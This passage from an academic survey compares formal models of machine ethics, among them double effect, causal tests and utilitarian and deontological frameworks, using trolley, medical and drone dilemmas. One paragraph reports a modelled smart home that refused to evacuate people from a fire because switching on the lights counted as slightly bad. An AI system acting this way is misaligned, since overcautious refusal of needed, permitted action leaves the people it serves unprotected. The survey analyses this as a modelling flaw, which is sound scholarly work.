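| --- | --- | --- |
| The act is not bad in itself | Passes: moving a switch violates no right | Passes: the push only moves the man |
| The harm is not a means, and so not intended | Passes: the fatal crash prevents nothing | Fails: the fatal crash prevents the crash with the five |
| The harm is proportionate | Passes: one death against five | Passes: one death against five |
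| Verdict | Permissible | Impermissible |

The verdicts differ only in the row about means, as the doctrine requires, and no rule contains a label such as `iKill`. This improves on the 2007 program. However, in the published output, the trolley also runs forward on the main track in the first step after you move the switch, so it is briefly on both tracks. The program then cancels the trolley's next move along the main track, which requires a priority that the article does not list.

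The proportionality rule has two weaknesses. It compares one event with another, so an action that causes two accidents with three deaths each could pass if it prevents one accident with five. It also works only when there is some good to weigh against the harm, so these rules don't forbid diverting the trolley into the worker for no reason when the main track is empty.

The program also has to choose either the switch or the push, because it has no option of doing nothing. If we put the five people on the side track and the one person on the main track, the switch fails the proportionality test and the push still uses the man as a means. The program then has no answer set, although the obvious answer is to leave the trolley alone.

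### When a harm happens to do some good

The rule about means can forbid too much. Suppose the worker on the side track is an organ donor, and after the trolley kills him his heart saves a patient in hospital. The crash leads to something desirable, so the program forbids moving the switch. But nobody diverted the trolley to get a heart, and saving the five did not depend on the worker's death. Under the doctrine, the test should be whether the harm is a means to the good that justifies the act, but the program checks whether the harm leads to any good at all.

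Thomson's loop case is harder. The side track curves back to the main track, so the trolley would come round and kill the five if the worker's body did not stop it. Many people still think you may move the switch. In Berreby and colleagues' program, the crash with the worker would prevent the crash with the five, so moving the switch is as bad as pushing the man.

The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect to permit such actions. It allows a harm that helps to bring about the good, provided that the agent does not intend the harm. Berreby and colleagues wanted to model this doctrine next, but they first needed a way to represent intentions, because their rule treats every means as intended and triple effect depends on separating what is a means from what is intended.

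### Four models and three treatments

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divided the process into four linked models:

- The action model takes the agent's actions and works out which events follow and which fluents hold.
- The causal model takes that history and works out which events are consequences of which actions.
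- The model of the Good assigns a value to each event.
- The model of the Right uses those causes and values to decide which actions are permissible.

A modeller can replace one of these without changing the others. The model of the Right contains eight principles, and the model of the Good has two versions, one based on values and one on rights. The weight of an event is the number of people affected, multiplied by how much the modeller thinks those people and the value or right involved matter. The program adds the weights of all the good and bad consequences, so it no longer compares only one event with another.

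In the example, a doctor has three experimental treatments for a serious disease and has to choose one for 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Gamma has a catch. Thirty of the fifty patients whom it cures survive only because they receive organs from the thirty whom it kills.

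On the first view of the Good, what matters is being helpful: curing people is helpful, killing them is the opposite, and leaving them as they were is neither. On the second view, what matters is respect for the right to life. The program permits these treatments:

| Principle | If the Good is helpfulness | If the Good is the right to life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing purely harmful | All | All |
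| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits must outweigh costs | Beta, Gamma | All |
| Act utilitarianism: the best total | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism: follow a beneficial rule | All | All |
| Code of conduct: never cause a death | None | None |
| Kant: treat people as ends | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Double effect rules out Gamma on both views because the deaths supply the organs. It rules out Alpha on the first view because Alpha kills more people than it cures.

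Act utilitarianism selects Gamma on the first view of what is good and Alpha on the second, although the medical facts stay the same. On the first view, the totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. On the second, any event that involves people without violating their right to life counts as good, so leaving 65 patients ill is worth 65, and the totals become 60, 50 and 40. Curing a patient is now worth no more than leaving him ill, so the program selects the treatment that kills the fewest people. The choice of what is good matters more here than the choice between several of the moral theories.

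The example also exposes weaknesses in two of the rules. The one for rule utilitarianism permits Alpha because the modeller put all three treatments under a single rule, "give uncertain cures", and Gamma's good results make up for Alpha's bad ones. If each treatment had its own rule, the program would forbid Alpha under rule utilitarianism. The rule for Kant forbids any act with a consequence that involves people but is not the aim of the act. Leaving a patient unchanged is such a consequence, so the program would forbid a perfectly safe drug that cured 99 patients out of 100.

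In the 2017 program, the modeller enters how many patients each treatment cures and kills. In *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* (2018), by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, the program derives these numbers from the patients' condition. The disease has six variants, and each treatment cures people with some variants and kills people with others. The doctor cannot tell in advance who has which variant. The modeller has less to assert in this version, but the transplants are automatic events, so choosing Gamma includes using the organs. The program never tests whether the doctor could give Gamma and decide about transplants later.

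### The house that would not evacuate

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library by Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel, also lets a modeller try several ethical theories on one situation. Bentzen and Lindner used it to implement their version of Kant's second formulation. A survey, *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), puts HERA in the same category as Berreby and colleagues' system because both combine different types of theory, but the two systems identify causes quite differently.

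HERA uses a structural causal model, which consists of variables and a mechanism for each consequence that states when it is true. For the switch case we could write:

`diverted := switch`
`worker_hit := diverted`
`five_live := diverted`

HERA uses the "but for" test from law, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If x and y are both true, we set x to false, ignore x's own mechanism and recalculate everything that depends on x. If y becomes false, x caused y. Setting `worker_hit` to false leaves `diverted` true, so the five still live and the worker's death is not a means. For the footbridge, the mechanisms are `man_hit := push` and `five_live := man_hit`. Setting `man_hit` to false makes `five_live` false too, so the man's death is a means. Both verdicts match those of Berreby and colleagues.

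Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a surprising result from Juno, their version of HERA. They wanted a smart home to evacuate people during a fire at night, and it had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The modellers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1 because the lights used electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10.

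The house refused to evacuate people because it would have had to turn on the lights, which was slightly bad. Without the lights, people could not have seen, left or been safe, so the lights were a means to a good end, and double effect forbids using a bad means however small the harm. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher publish, turning on the lights also breaks the condition about intention, because the lights being on is an intended consequence with a negative value.

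They are inclined to describe the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The bad thing is then the electricity use, which doesn't help anyone to see, so it is no longer a means. This correction is sensible, but it changes the verdict without changing anything about the house. Berreby and colleagues' system has the same weakness, because the modeller decides where one event ends and the next begins. The modeller no longer has to label a harm as a means, but can still make it one by choosing a different description.

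*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out another limitation of HERA. A person has to build the causal model in advance, and the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change.

### Two factories and one river

The "but for" test fails when either of two causes is sufficient. In Sarmiento and colleagues' example, a village gets its drinking water from a lake-fed river. The village's treatment plant can clean the water only if pollution stays below a certain level. One factory near the lake makes loudspeakers, and another makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally treats its waste, but its equipment has broken down. Waste from either factory is now enough to leave the village without drinking water.

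Suppose both factories start production at the same time. If either one had not started, the other would still have left the village without water. By the but-for test, then, neither factory caused the harm.

This creates a problem for double effect. Suppose two men stand on the footbridge, each heavy enough to stop the trolley, and you push both. Without the first man, the second would still have stopped the trolley, and vice versa. Dennis and Fisher's test changes one variable at a time, so under it neither death is a means to saving the five. Since two deaths are fewer than five, double effect then permits you to push both men, although it forbids you to push one. The modeller could avoid this by using a single variable for "both men are hit", but then the verdict again depends on how the modeller describes the case.

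Sarmiento and colleagues use a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright developed for such cases. Under his NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. It does not have to be necessary for the result itself. They adapted the test to a language of fluents and events in which several events can occur at once. For the village, it works backwards from the harm:

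1. The village has no water because its treatment plant failed.
2. The plant failed because the pollution was too high, and the pollution was too high because of a discharge of waste.
3. The discharge had the trigger "there is loudspeaker waste, or there is medicine waste and the medicine factory's equipment is broken".
4. The program looks for the smallest sets of true facts that satisfy the trigger. There are two: the loudspeaker waste alone, and the medicine waste together with the broken equipment.
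5. For each fact in those sets, the program finds the event that made it true. It finds the start of production at both factories and the earlier breakdown.

The search stops at actions and at facts that were already true at the start. Both factories caused the harm, as most people would say.

Now suppose that the medicine factory starts a few hours later, when the loudspeaker factory has already pushed the pollution above the limit. The "but for" test still finds no cause. Sarmiento and colleagues' program identifies only the loudspeaker factory, because it counts an event as a cause only of changes the event actually makes, and the limit had already been exceeded when the medicine factory started. The 2015 program lacked this restriction. If Billy threw his rock just after Suzy threw hers and hit the broken glass, that program would count both throws as causes of the bottle shattering,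 unless the modeller made an intact bottle a precondition.

The program is a short set of rules in answer set programming. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that it is sound and complete, meaning it derives all the causes their definition implies and no others. The proof does not show that the definition is right. They support the definition by its results in cases like the village, and by Wright's argument that a court should establish what caused an injury before deciding who is responsible. The program identifies both factories as causes when they start together, but it does not determine whether making medicine for patients is a better excuse than making loudspeakers.

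When applied to the two men on the bridge, the definition counts each collision as a cause of the trolley's stopping. It cannot yet link the stopping to the survival of the five. They were alive at the start and nothing changed that, so the program would trace their survival to the initial state rather than to anything you did. Making the link requires the relation of prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues left for later work. Without it, the 2022 program cannot reach either trolley verdict, although it can handle two sufficient causes. The 2015 program can evaluate both trolley cases, despite its cruder account of causation.

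The 2022 definition also leaves out what agents believe. Members of the same Paris group considered beliefs in their 2025 study of Pablo's two lies.

### Representing what the agent intends

None of these causal tests depends on why you act. Suppose you hate the worker on the side track and move the switch only to kill him. The trolley takes the same route and the same people live and die as if you had wanted to save the five, so Berreby and colleagues' program permits the action. Some philosophers would agree and say that you did a permissible thing for a terrible reason. But the traditional doctrine also has a condition about intention, which you have violated.

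Govindarajulu and Bringsjord keep that condition separate. They use a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus, which adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to the event calculus. `I(a, t, p)` means that agent a intends at time t that p be the case. They permit an action under double effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
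2. Over a chosen period, its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

A fifth condition is that the agent would prefer not to be in the situation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider this an important part of the doctrine but leave it out of the formal version because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would want if things were different.

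If you move the switch in order to kill the worker, you fail the third condition, whatever the causal chain looks like. You meet that condition if the program can prove that you intend a good effect and cannot prove that you intend a bad one. A program with little information about you will therefore miss bad motives, much as `not dangerous(visitor)` holds for every stranger.

Their test for a means removes things from the story, whereas HERA changes the truth of a statement. One effect is a means to another if the second no longer follows when we delete every statement that mentions the things involved in the first. The five still live if we remove the worker on the side track, so the harm to him is a side effect, but they die if we remove the man on the bridge, so the harm to him is a means. The formula in the article mistakenly keeps only the statements it should delete, but the accompanying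 explanation is clear.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that this is only a first attempt. In their example of hitting a window with a bat, the test correctly counts the blow as the means of breaking the window, but partly for the silly reason that without the window there is nothing to break. The test also has trouble when either of two causes would be enough. If we remove one of the two heavy men, the other still stops the trolley, so neither man's death counts as a means. The organ donor case is also a problem, since without the worker the patient would have no heart.

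They also argue that ordinary logic programs are the wrong tool for this work. In ordinary logic, we can replace one name with another for the same thing. If the man on the bridge is the mayor, then "you pushed the man on the bridge" implies "you pushed the mayor". But "you believe that you pushed the man on the bridge" does not imply "you believe that you pushed the mayor", because you may not know who he is. A program that allows such replacements inside beliefs and intentions can soon contradict itself. This is a good reason to want a richer logic for intentions, but a weaker objection to Berreby and colleagues' program, which contains no beliefs or intentions.

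Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define double effect partly in terms of what the program can prove, and their richer logic cannot express that definition. Berreby and colleagues object that an agent therefore cannot reason about whether double effect permits an action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede this, and give "a knows that b knows that c's action is permissible" as an example of what they would like to express. Automating the proofs is also difficult. Two years later, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, were still sketching an algorithm to help with part of the task.

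The program also needs a source for the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that their conditions could be used to check an existing system of any design, if it exposes a few facts about its model. This seems workable for a planner that keeps an explicit list of its goals. Without such a list, somebody has to supply the intentions by hand, as Pereira and Saptawijaya did with `iKill`.

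## How does the model of Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier judge a decision?

Bonnemains and colleagues leave intentions out of their model, which avoids the problem of supplying them. They published the model in 2016 and revised it in 2018. It describes a situation once and then evaluates a decision using three ethical frameworks, which are formal models of utilitarianism, deontological ethics and the doctrine of double effect. Each framework gives its own verdict, so the verdicts can conflict.

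### From a decision to a new state of the world

The model describes the world with facts, each of which has two opposed values, such as "the man is alive" and "the man is dead". Sometimes the modeller has to choose what the opposite is, since the opposite of a gain could be a loss or simply no gain. A world state is a list of facts with their current values. The footbridge case starts in the state

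`i = [man alive, five alive]`

A single fact represents all five workers here, so either all of them live or all of them die. If the trolley might kill only three, the modeller would need more facts.

The agent then makes a decision, which may be to act, to let somebody else act, or to do nothing and let the world evolve. Bonnemains and colleagues prefer decisions to the actions used in most earlier work because decisions cover all three cases. The function `Event(d)` gives the event that results from decision d, and `Consequence(e, i)` gives the state that event e produces from state i.

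| Decision | Event | Resulting state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push the man | The trolley hits the man | [man dead, five alive] |
| Do nothing | The trolley hits the five | [man alive, five dead] |

Bonnemains and colleagues point out that facts in this model are close to the fluents of the event calculus. But here the modeller writes each row of the table directly, while Berreby and colleagues' program moves the trolley along the track until it reaches somebody. `Event` returns exactly one event for each decision, so the model cannot allow for the possibility that the man is too light to stop the trolley. This fits the assumption that the agent knows every option and all its effects. Another simplifying assumption is that all human lives count equally, so the modeller does not have to compare the man with the workers.

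Two more functions, `Positive` and `Negative`, return the facts in the resulting state that the agent considers good and bad. No fact can be both. If you push the man, the positive fact is that the five are alive and the negative fact is that the man is dead. If you do nothing, the positive fact is that the man is alive and the negative fact is that the five are dead. A fact can count as positive even if it was already true before the decision, as when you push the man and the five stay alive.

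Sarmiento and colleagues warn against attributing every change between the first state and the last to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track, whoever moves the switch did not cause that death. Bonnemains and colleagues partly avoid this error because they include only facts whose values depend on the decision, which excludes a death that the hitman would cause in any case. But the modeller has to apply this test by hand, because the model cannot detect that the hitman was responsible.

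Each framework has a function `Judgement(d, i)`, which takes a decision and the initial state and returns one of three verdicts. A decision is acceptable if it violates none of the framework's principles, unacceptable if it violates at least one, and undetermined if the framework cannot establish either.

### The better good and the lesser evil

The framework for judging outcomes was "consequentialist" in the 2016 version and is more specifically utilitarian in the 2018 version, on the ground that people design most machines to be helpful rather than selfish. It relies on the modeller to supply a preference relation between facts. This relation is a strict order, so no fact is preferable to itself, two facts cannot each be preferable to the other, and if a is preferable to b and b to c, then a is preferable to c.

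A decision d1 is better than a decision d2 if it meets two conditions:

- **The better good:** the positive facts that result from d1 are preferable to those that result from d2.
- **The lesser evil:** the negative facts that result from d1 are preferable to those that result from d2.

If d1 is better, it is acceptable and d2 is unacceptable. If neither is better, both are undetermined. With more than two decisions, a decision must be better than all the others to be acceptable, and it is unacceptable if any other is better. Comparing sets of facts also requires an aggregation criterion, a rule for extending comparisons of single facts to sets, but in the trolley cases each set contains only one fact.

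This framework compares goods with goods and harms with harms. It never subtracts harm from good, as utilitarians usually do to find the option with the best balance. Suppose one drug cures a painful disease but leaves the patient slightly deaf, and another only dulls the pain but causes nothing worse than a headache. The cure is the better good and the headache is the lesser evil, so both drugs are undetermined, however terrible the disease. This avoids having to measure pain and deafness on the same scale, but it leaves many cases undecided where a utilitarian would expect an answer.

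It also cannot handle a tie. If two levers would both divert the trolley onto the same side track, pulling either is better than doing nothing, but neither is better than the other. Doing nothing is therefore unacceptable and both levers are undetermined, whereas a person would pull either one.

The preferences may not carry over from one situation to another. Bonnemains and colleagues observe that someone who would accept a painful foot to stop a crystal glass from breaking would not necessarily cut their finger to get back a ring.

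### Good, neutral and bad decisions

The deontological framework ignores outcomes. A function called `DecisionNature` labels each decision good, neutral or bad, and the framework rejects only the bad ones. Since it accepts good and neutral decisions alike, it often accepts several options without choosing among them.

The modeller supplies the labels, and choosing them is the difficult part. Bonnemains and colleagues give "to kill" as an example of a bad decision but do not explain how to label decisions in general, which they admit is hard. For example, reporting a criminal to the authorities is different from reporting somebody in 1945, and it is unclear whether saying nothing is bad when you witness one person lying to another.

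`DecisionNature` takes only the decision as input, not the situation, so it cannot label "report him" good in one situation and bad in another. The modeller has to define two decisions, such as "report a burglar" and "report a neighbour to the Gestapo", or write a new set of labels for each case. Either way, the modeller has to judge whether reporting is good or bad before the framework is applied.

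The 2016 version had a fourth label, "undetermined", for decisions whose nature the agent could not establish, and the deontological framework returned an undetermined verdict for them. The 2018 version drops the label, so the framework always accepts or rejects a decision, although Bonnemains and colleagues still say in their conclusion that the nature of some decisions may be impossible to judge. The earlier version seems better, because a system that advises people should be able to report when it cannot determine whether a decision is wrong.

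### Double effect as three rules

The third framework accepts a decision only if it satisfies all of these rules:

1. **Deontological rule:** the decision is good or neutral.
2. **Collateral damage rule:** no negative fact is a means to a positive fact.
3. **Proportionality rule:** the negative facts are proportional to the positive facts.

The collateral damage rule uses an operator from temporal logic, F, which means "eventually". The formula

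`p ⊢ F q`

means that the occurrence of p induces the occurrence of q, sooner or later, in all possible futures. Bonnemains and colleagues give the example that buying candy leads to possessing candy. They added the relation because `Consequence` does not distinguish an event that brings something about from one that stops something that was going to happen anyway. A decision satisfies the rule if there is no negative fact n and positive fact p in the resulting state such that `n ⊢ F p`.

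For the footbridge, the modeller states `man dead ⊢ F five alive`. For the switch, the modeller states that the worker's death leads to nothing positive. These statements are sensible, but the temporal operator does not justify them. The switch case has only two possible futures, and the five survive in the only one where the worker dies. If the formula depended only on what happens in each future, his death would therefore count as a means, and the framework would reject the switch.

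The distinction therefore depends on the word "induces", which the model does not define. The modeller has to know already whether the harm is a means, much as Pereira and Saptawijaya did, whereas users of HERA or of Berreby and colleagues' program do not.

The proportionality rule uses a relation that holds between two facts if the first matters less than the second or about as much. Setting traps is proportional to a cockroach infestation, but dropping an atomic bomb on the house is not. The relation need not hold in both directions. For example, hitting somebody is a proportional response to being threatened with a gun, but threatening somebody with a gun is not a proportional response to being hit.

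Bonnemains and colleagues introduced this relation partly because they thought Berreby and colleagues' account of proportionality was too limited, since it only counts people. Their relation can also compare a lie with a theft or a theft with a murder. They assume it is transitive, so if a lie is proportional to a theft and a theft to a murder, a lie is proportional to a murder.

Transitivity does not suit a relation like "matters about as much as". Losing 101 euros matters about as much as losing 100, losing 100 matters about as much as losing 99, and so on. By transitivity, losing 101 euros is proportional to losing one euro. A modeller can prevent this by sorting losses into bands and counting losses as close only if they share a band, but two almost identical losses may then fall into different bands.

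### The footbridge under each framework

In the footbridge case, the modeller prefers five people alive to one man alive, and one man dead to five people dead. Pushing the man is therefore both the better good and the lesser evil, so the utilitarian framework accepts it and rejects doing nothing.

For the deontological framework, Bonnemains and colleagues assume that pushing the man is bad and inaction is neutral. The framework therefore gives the opposite verdicts, rejecting the push and accepting inaction.

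Double effect rejects both decisions, for different reasons:

| Rule | Push the man | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | Fails: the decision is bad | Passes: the decision is neutral |
| Collateral damage | Fails: the man's death saves the five | Passes: the deaths of the five do not save the man |
| Proportionality | Passes: one death for five lives | Fails: five deaths for one life |
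| Verdict | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

In the switch case, the modeller labels both moving the switch and doing nothing as neutral. The 2016 paper gives the verdicts for the two cases:

| Decision | Utilitarian (or consequentialist) | Deontological | Double effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the switch | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Do nothing at the switch | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
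| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing on the footbridge | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

As expected, only the framework based on outcomes treats the two cases alike. More surprisingly, moving the switch satisfies all three frameworks. Because it overrides no principle in the model, the most famous dilemma in the field does not meet Bonnemains and colleagues' own definition of a dilemma. It does meet the broader definition in the ETHICAA white paper, because someone dies whatever the agent does.

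Bonnemains and colleagues also measured how often the frameworks agree, using the two trolley cases and a drone case. They found that consequentialism and deontology are quite different, and that double effect is close to both. The table above shows the same pattern for four decisions. Consequentialism and deontology agree on one, while double effect agrees with consequentialism on three and with deontology on two.

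Part of this agreement comes from how they built the frameworks. Double effect contains the deontological rule, so it can never accept a decision that the deontological framework rejects. The rest depends on the labels and preferences that the modeller chose for a handful of stories, so we can infer little from the figures about how the moral theories would compare in general.

### Why double effect leaves no permissible option

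Most people who apply double effect to the footbridge case conclude that you should not push the man. If an act fails the traditional doctrine's conditions, you refrain, and refraining normally needs no further justification. According to Dennis and Fisher, Foot asked about the difference between action and inaction, among other questions, in the paper that introduced the trolley problem.

That difference disappears when doing nothing counts as a decision like any other. `Event(do nothing)` is "the trolley hits the five", so the five deaths result from your decision just as the man's death results from pushing him. They then have to be proportional to the good you achieve by doing nothing, which is the man's survival. Five deaths are not proportional to one life, so doing nothing fails this test.

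The same reasoning gives an odd result in another of Foot's cases, where a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five patients. Double effect forbids killing him, because the act is bad and his death is a means to saving the others. But if the surgeon does nothing, five people die and one lives, which violates the proportionality rule, so the framework also rules out doing nothing.

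Bonnemains and colleagues could defend their approach with a different example. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and you stay on the bank to keep your clothes dry. A doctrine that judges only actions gives no grounds for objecting. In their model, the child's death is a result of doing nothing, and the only good result is dry clothes, which don't outweigh the death, so double effect rightly rules out the decision.

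Berreby and colleagues accept that somebody can be responsible for failing to rescue a drowning child, but say that acting and failing to act don't carry equal causal responsibility. Their program never has to judge inaction. If we added an action called `wait` that had no effects, the program would permit it on the footbridge, because no causal chain leads from `wait` to the crash. For the same reason, it would permit waiting beside a pond while a child drowns.

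Neither version handles all of these cases. One repair would keep inaction as a decision but require proportionality only when another available decision satisfies the deontological and collateral damage rules. You would then have to rescue the child, because wading into a pond is permissible, but the surgeon would not have to kill anybody and you could leave the man on the bridge. This would make the verdict on one decision depend on the alternatives, as it already does in the utilitarian framework but not under the rules for double effect.

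As the model stands, an agent that follows only the doctrine of double effect has no acceptable decision in the footbridge case. Pushing the man breaks two rules and doing nothing breaks one, but nothing in the model justifies counting broken rules or treating them as equally serious. Consulting all three frameworks does not settle the matter either. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that voting systems might be worth considering to compare the verdicts, but each decision gets one acceptance and two rejections. A machine that only advises an operator could still explain that pushing uses the man as a means and that doing nothing lets five people die to spare one, but a machine that has to act by itself would need a further rule.

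### Two formal versions of the same doctrine

Berreby and colleagues' 2015 program also forbids pushing the man, but the two models represent the doctrine differently:

| | Berreby and colleagues | Bonnemains and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing, considered in itself | Neutral | Bad |
| Whether a harm is a means | The program derives it from events | The modeller states it |
| Proportionality | Compares numbers of people | Uses a relation that the modeller supplies |
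| Intention | Equivalent to using something as a means | Left out, since the agent never wishes harm |
| Doing nothing | Not an option | A decision with its own effects |

The disagreement about pushing matters most in this case. Berreby and colleagues accept that pushing somebody off a bridge is wrong, but they think that pushing alone, unlike stealing or lying, is not. In their program, then, the push fails only because the man's death is a means, whereas in Bonnemains and colleagues' model the push is also bad in itself.

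Most of us object to being shoved whatever happens next, which is some reason to call the push bad. But if pushing the man is bad in itself, both the deontological framework and double effect also forbid you to push him off the track to save him from the trolley. A sensible modeller would label that push neutral or good because it sends him to safety and not into the trolley's path, but the deontological framework is supposed to ignore such consequences.

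The results also depend heavily on the label. If we change it to neutral, as Berreby and colleagues would, the push is still unacceptable under double effect because of the collateral damage rule, but it becomes acceptable under the deontological framework. Every decision in both trolley cases would then be acceptable under that framework, so it would no longer differ from utilitarianism on pushing the man.

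Deleting the collateral damage rule changes no verdict in either trolley case, as long as the push is still labelled bad. The push still fails because it is bad, and doing nothing still fails because it is disproportionate. In this model, the collateral damage rule only adds a second reason to reject the push, which the deontological rule already excludes, although Bonnemains and colleagues say the footbridge case shows how useful the rule is. The footbridge case is a better test of Berreby and colleagues' version, where the push would be permissible without the rule about means.

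Sarmiento and colleagues' complaint about linking the switch directly to the death is only partly fair. The model does link moving the switch directly to the worker's death, with no account of the trolley's movement in between, but it does not infer from this that moving the switch is bad. It uses the label "neutral", which the modeller chose separately. The lack of a causal account is a bigger problem for the collateral damage rule, where the modeller has to supply the missing link by hand.

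### What the agent wishes and what kind of agent it is

Bonnemains and colleagues write that harm must be neither an end nor a means, but their formula rules out harm only as a means. They explain that the model does not yet involve intention and that, for simplicity, they assume an agent never wishes negative facts to happen. In 2016 they justified this assumption on the grounds that nobody would design the agent to do evil.

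This assumption is fair for a well-designed machine but weaker for the person working with it. If an operator who hates the worker on the side track asks about moving the switch, the framework accepts the move, as Berreby and colleagues' program would, because it cannot represent what the operator wants.

A little more notation would fill the gap. Dennis and Fisher's smart home has a list that pairs each action with its intended consequences. For example, it pairs attempting an evacuation with people leaving the house. With a similar list, the collateral damage rule could also require that no negative fact be among the decision's intended consequences. The modeller would still have to find out what the operator intends, which is harder.

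Bonnemains and colleagues left out virtue ethics for two reasons. In 2016 they cited an article, with a French title about whether a drone is courageous, for the view that virtues are too human to attribute to a machine. In 2018 they argued that an agent seems to have to respect virtues over time to be virtuous, since being generous once does not make anybody generous. `Judgement` takes one decision and one initial state, so it has no access to the agent's past or future decisions. A virtue framework would need at least a record of past decisions as a further input. They also suggested that people might regard a machine with a system of moral values as virtuous, and planned to examine this in later work.

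## Why do the three ethical frameworks disagree about the drone dilemma?

In each trolley case, a decision has one good result and one bad one, so decisions are easy to compare. Bonnemains and colleagues designed a harder case, the drone dilemma, in which a decision can have several good or bad results, some affecting people and others equipment.

A military drone is on its way to destroy an automated missile launcher. According to intelligence reports, the launcher's target is a strategically important ammunition factory on the drone's own side. But a missile is already flying towards a supply shed near civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the launcher free to fire at the factory. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

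The model describes the situation with four facts:

| Fact | At the start | If the drone blocks the missile | If the drone destroys the launcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civilians | Safe | Safe | Harmed |
| Drone | Undamaged | Destroyed | Undamaged |
| Goal of destroying the launcher | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Factory | Undamaged | Threatened | Undamaged |

Blocking the missile has one positive result, the civilians' safety, and three negative ones. Destroying the launcher has three positive results and a single negative one, the harm to the civilians.

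Some of these values are awkward. "Undamaged" and "threatened" are not opposites, because the launcher threatens the factory from the start without having damaged it. The goal is "not reached" both at the start and after the drone blocks the missile, when the drone can no longer reach it. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest a third value, "compromised". Each decision also leads to exactly one event, so in the model the harm to the civilians results from the destruction of the launcher, although the missile harms them.

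### Ranking people above goods

The utilitarian framework requires a preference between possible results. Bonnemains and colleagues do not specify how many civilians are in danger or what the factory is worth. Even with those figures, there would be no obvious way to compare a number of people with a sum of money.

They therefore assign each fact to a field, which is a category of things that matter. The civilians belong to the human field, and the drone, the goal and the factory belong to the field of goods. The modeller may then rank one field above another. If people rank above goods, two rules follow:

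- Any positive fact about people is preferable to any positive fact about goods.
- Any negative fact about goods is preferable to any negative fact about people.

This ranking ignores the size of a gain or loss. The model records only that the civilians are "harmed", so a few cuts from flying glass would outweigh the loss of the factory. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that the ranking could therefore lead to "questionable conclusions". A modeller could add a third field for minor injuries and rank it below goods, but would then have to decide which injuries are minor. The fields also do not show that an ammunition factory matters partly because lives may depend on it.

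### Comparing one set of facts with another

The frameworks also need an aggregation criterion to compare sets of facts, such as the three losses that follow from blocking the missile. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two, which they adapted from work on preferences that Saurel had published with Cayrol and Royer in 1993. Let R be a relation between single facts, either "is preferable to" or "is proportional to". It extends to two sets F and G in one of these ways:

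- **Each for one:** for every fact f in F, there is a fact g in G such that f R g.
- **One for each:** for every fact g in G, there is a fact f in F such that f R g.

The first criterion, which Bonnemains and colleagues called "democratic" in 2016, checks every member of the first set. The second, which they called "elitist", checks every member of the second set. They illustrated both with Sam, who wants a candy and considers stealing it. Sam considers the guilt he would feel proportional to having a candy, but he considers the punishment he would face out of proportion. The criteria are used to decide whether the set {guilt, punishment} is proportional to the set {candy}.

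Under "each for one", both harms, the guilt and the punishment, must be proportional to some good. The theft fails because the punishment is not. Under "one for each", the candy needs only one harm that is proportional to it, so the theft passes because the guilt is proportional.

The two criteria give the same result for each of Sam's other options. If he buys the candy, he loses his money but the seller adds a free lollipop. He considers the loss proportional to either the candy or the lollipop, so buying meets both criteria. If he kills the seller, he goes to jail and never has candy again. Killing fails both criteria because he considers neither harm proportional to a candy.

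The criteria can also rank the same two sets in opposite orders. In the 2018 article, Bonnemains and colleagues add "not becoming a murderer" to the footbridge case as a good result of doing nothing. Suppose the agent cares most about not becoming a murderer, then about the five, then about the man. Pushing the man yields {five alive}, and doing nothing yields {not a murderer, man alive}. Under "each for one", the result of pushing ranks higher because saving the five is preferable to saving the man. Under "one for each", the result of doing nothing ranks higher because not becoming a murderer is preferable to saving the five.

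### How each framework reaches its verdict

If we do not rank the fields, the utilitarian framework cannot compare the civilians with the drone, the goal or the factory. Neither decision is better than the other, so both are undetermined.

If we rank people above goods, blocking the missile is the better good, because the civilians' safety is preferable to each of the three positive results of destroying the launcher. It is also the lesser evil, because each of its three losses is preferable to harming the civilians. Both aggregation criteria give this result, so blocking the missile is acceptable and destroying the launcher is unacceptable.

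For the deontological framework, Bonnemains and colleagues assume that both decisions are good in this context, so both are acceptable under it and the drone has no deontological reason to prefer one over the other.

Double effect also needs to know which harms are proportional to which goods. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that each loss from blocking the missile is proportional to the civilians' safety. They also assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory, but not to keeping the drone undamaged. The rules then give these results:

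| Rule | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | Passes: the decision is good | Passes: the decision is good |
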